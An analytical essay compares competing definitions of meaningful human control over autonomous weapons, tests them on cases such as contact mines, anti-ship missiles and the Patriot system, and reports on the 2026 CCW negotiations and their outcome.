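Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a definition of meaningful human control in a 2015 paper for CNAS. They pointed out that soldiers have used weapons they couldn't steer or recall for most of history, so a standard requiring control until impact would rule out arrows and artillery shells. Under their definition, a person must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. These conditions apply before launch, and nobody has to watch the attack or be able to stop it.

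The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) began from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions:

- **Tracking:** What the system does must vary with the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander would not attack a ship carrying civilians, the system must behave differently when civilians are on board.
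- **Tracing:** It must be possible to trace the result to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, an operator who steers a drone by hand may lack control if they don't understand what is on the screen, and a very capable machine might be under human control when nobody is steering it. Better sensors can also increase human control, even if they leave people with less to do.

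The ICRC has concentrated on limits that a commander could check. In 2021 it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also recommended that people supervise the weapons and be able to intervene or switch them off in time. It recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people.

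The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the limit on targets, which would confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank will almost certainly still be a military objective two hours later. The limit therefore keeps a commander's judgement valid for longer, which matters a great deal if nobody can revise it after launch.

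### Safety, law and morality

People often conflate different kinds of arguments for human control. ICRC (2025) lists them separately, as risks to civilians, difficulties in complying with the law, and ethical concerns.

The safety argument for human control is that people catch errors that machines miss. The evidence from accidents so far is mixed. Helicopter pilots over Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, but the captain of the Vincennes fired at an airliner that his ship's computers showed climbing.

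The legal argument for human control is that the law of war makes people responsible for distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and taking feasible precautions. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when or where. That makes the expected harm hard to weigh. A commander who released such a weapon without considering civilians would have failed in these duties even if it happened to hit only tanks.

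Someone must also be held accountable after an attack. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

The moral argument against autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so. Cordula Droege, a director at the ICRC, says there is no need to ban every autonomous weapon but calls the targeting of people by machines a moral line that nobody may cross, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). The objection applies most clearly when the machine finds and kills an enemy soldier as intended. In August 2026, Al-Monitor reported that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon being used to target people directly.

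Accidents bear directly only on the safety argument. If a search munition made no mistakes in 10,000 attacks, that would be a strong reply to people who fear errors, but it would not show whether its commanders had made the judgements the law requires, or whether a machine may kill a soldier at all. Similarly, if a Phalanx gun hit a friendly ship, that would not be evidence that machines wrong the people they kill.

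Accidents have some indirect bearing on accountability. People gave the orders in both the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdown of a Navy jet in 2003. Investigators found no negligence in the first case, and Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted in the second. Having a human decision-maker makes it possible to hold someone accountable, but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

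Besides the moral argument, the ICRC gives other reasons for its proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. Its working paper says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. These worries are sensible, but the line between people and objects is less clear than it seems, because a warship may have hundreds of people on board and a tank crew can surrender too.

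### A mine, a search missile and a Patriot battery

The accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. The examples used here are an anchored contact mine that stays live for months in a strait, a Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) fired based on an hour-old sighting, and a Patriot battery in automatic mode with the software and crews of 2003. The conclusions below are inferred from the accounts, not stated in them.

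| | Contact mine | TASM | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails unless the waters are closed to other ships | Passes over empty sea, fails in a shipping lane | Fails, mainly on training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Traceable, but responds to almost no relevant facts | Traceable, but responds to few relevant facts | Responds to more facts, but is harder to trace |
| ICRC limits | Fails on targets, duration and supervision | Brief, but unsupervised and over a wide area | Passes most of them on paper |

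The officer who lays a mine knows exactly what it will do, so the mine easily meets the tracing condition. But it fails the tracking condition badly, because it explodes in the same way under a battleship and a ferry. For Horowitz and Scharre, the problem is how little the officer knows about which ships will come. Suppose a fishing boat strays into the minefield once every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives is about 0.2% within half an hour and 95% within 30 days. An officer who had just looked at the strait could make an informed decision about the next half hour, but hardly about the next month. Hague Convention VIII tried to address the same problem by requiring drifting mines to become harmless after an hour.

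The accounts disagree about firing a TASM when a patrol aircraft has confirmed that only enemy warships are in the area. The crew then knows enough to make a lawful decision, which would probably satisfy Horowitz and Scharre. But the missile's seeker still can't respond to the difference between a warship and a merchant ship. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the relevant system includes the crew and the aircraft, which did check for merchant ships. That seems reasonable before launch but much less so once the missile is on its own.

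The ICRC's limit on targets is also hard to apply here. A warship is a military objective by nature, so the crew would be aiming at a permitted type of target, but the seeker can't limit the attack to warships. The rule prevents an attack on a freighter only if the weapon can recognise warships or no other ships are in the area.

Patriot is the most uncomfortable case. It was defending a fixed place against missiles, which are military objects, and the soldiers supervising it could stop it. It would pass a checklist of targets, area and supervision, yet it helped to kill three friendly airmen. Horowitz and Scharre's account addresses the problem because it includes training and testing. In Hawley's version of the second shootdown, an officer readied the launchers without realising that they would fire, which is not an informed decision. The tracing condition addresses the problem less surely,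 because it requires only one person to have the necessary understanding, and an engineer might have had it even though the soldiers didn't.

The ICRC also asks for effective supervision, and in its 2026 paper it insists on realistic testing and predictable behaviour. These are the requirements that would have excluded the Patriot of 2003, though someone would have had to test whether the crews met them.

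A Phalanx on a lone ship would probably satisfy all three accounts, so they probably all allow a machine to fire by itself in some cases. They disagree about how much a person has to know beforehand, and whether good knowledge can make up for a weapon that can't tell its targets apart.

### Nominal approval

Critics of human control say it can become a formality. A tired officer with a long list of targets may approve them all without exercising any judgement, and the attack is still recorded as a human decision. The strike on the school in Minab had human approval.

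Supporters can answer that a definition such as Horowitz and Scharre's already excludes uninformed decisions. That is true, but a rule becomes harder to verify the more it depends on the quality of a decision. An inspector can establish that an officer pressed a button and how many seconds it took, but can't easily tell whether the officer thought about the decision.

Nominal control may also be worse than none, because it puts the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs responsibility for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This is a serious objection for the legal argument, since the demand that someone answer for the attack would be met by choosing the wrong person. A partial remedy is to also hold accountable the commander who set the pace and the officials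 who approved the weapon.

### When seconds count

Requiring approval can kill people, because a warship's crew may not have time to approve every shot at incoming missiles.

This is a decisive argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, but few governments or campaigners ask for that in last-second defence. The crew of a gun like Phalanx controls it mostly by deciding when to switch it on. Türkiye, which opposes a binding treaty, made a point of recording that the experts' references to control should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript of their meeting on 4 September 2026. Most treaty supporters could accept that point.

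The objection is weak for a munition that searches for vehicles for two hours. A slow decision may lose the target, and that can also get people killed if the target is a launcher about to fire. But the people who plan such an attack usually have time to think before launch, and two of the three accounts put most of the control at that stage.

### Outcomes against procedure

CNA, whose researchers traced many civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification by people, argues more fundamentally that diplomats have concentrated too much on the moment of firing. It would judge a weapon by the harm it does and spread human involvement over the whole targeting process, including intelligence, planning and the review of past mistakes. Software that warned a pilot about children nearby might save more lives than a second approval.

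If people make more errors than a machine, requiring a person leads to more errors, which is a strong objection to the safety argument for human control. In resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly also accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

One practical reply is that a state has to decide whether to field a weapon before it has any record of the harm the weapon causes. Until those data exist, the state can bound the damage by limiting the weapon's operating time, area and targets, even without knowing its error rate.

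The other reply is that outcomes are not all that matters. Suppose soldiers wrongly killed eight bystanders in every 1,000 attacks and a machine only five. Someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill would have to keep using soldiers and accept three more deaths per 1,000 attacks. That position is coherent, but its supporters ought to acknowledge those deaths. CNA's argument doesn't refute it, since no casualty count could show that it is acceptable for a machine to decide to kill.

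### What the experts agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members told their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

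The report's nonbinding elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirm that the law of war applies. They require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with that law, and include measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability.

Negotiators had dropped the word "meaningful". Earlier drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but the United States objected even to that. It considered such control a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks. It also thought that states understood the various phrases differently, and wanted to spell out the existing legal rules and specific measures for following them. This is consistent with its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also doesn't specify how much judgment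 is required.

The final word order matters a little because "control and human judgment" does not explicitly attribute the control to humans. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text specifies that humans exercise the control.

The description of an autonomous weapon may turn out to matter more than the phrase "meaningful human control". The chair of the expert group in Geneva explained that the group's description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The US directive instead classifies a weapon by how the military intends to use it. A drone whose software could choose and attack targets, but whose operator always makes the choice, would be semi-autonomous under the directive, yet it seems to fit the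 Geneva description of an autonomous weapon.

According to the chair, a particular formation also counts as a specific group of targets if the attackers have identified it themselves. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. A missile that searches a wide circle for any large ship would therefore count as autonomous, even though the crew that fired it had a particular ship in mind.

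The group gave up several safeguards to reach consensus. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway also regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of the legal review of weapons after modification. The text also left out the two bans the ICRC had sought. The ICRC called the lack of operational guidance "a missed opportunity", though "far from a dead end".

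These losses matter more for preventing accidents than the word "meaningful". An operator can't make an informed decision about a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and investigators can't learn from an attack they can't reconstruct. The US said that states needed more time on modifications. Its own directive already requires new tests after software changes, so it evidently sees the danger, but that doesn't mean it accepts an international rule.

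### Two more years

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favor. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to A News. The committee decides by majority vote, and its resolutions don't bind the CCW.

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with both bans and controls (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). According to Khaama Press, citing Reuters, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Around 100 countries supported binding rules.

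The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them in somewhat different ways. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. At the conference, Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

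In September the American delegation praised the experts' text and asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. These exchanges could be useful, since almost nothing is public about how militaries limit autonomous weapons, but they could also let states put off accepting any new duty for years. Israel welcomed the report, stressed that the text did not prejudge the nature of any outcome, and was ready to keep talking.

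Other states joined the usual three opponents. India wanted further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. The Guardian reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were also among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but negotiations need not produce a legally binding instrument.

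The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after all-night talks. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and are to recommend its legal form in 2028. A binding protocol remains possible, but any member can still block it.

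Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for the two bans and for restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

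Both accounts are fair. The members have agreed for the first time to work on an instrument, and they start from a shared description of the weapons, which they lacked for more than a decade. But the opponents conceded nothing that would require them to change a weapon.

Treaty supporters could proceed without the consent of Russia or the United States by moving to the General Assembly, or by negotiating outside the UN as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore's delegate gave the main reason for hesitating, which is that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build and use these weapons. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against leaving the CCW. A treaty without the major powers might still put pressure on them and bind the many countries that buy drones from abroad, but it would do little, at least at first, about the weapons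 that Russia and the United States make for themselves.
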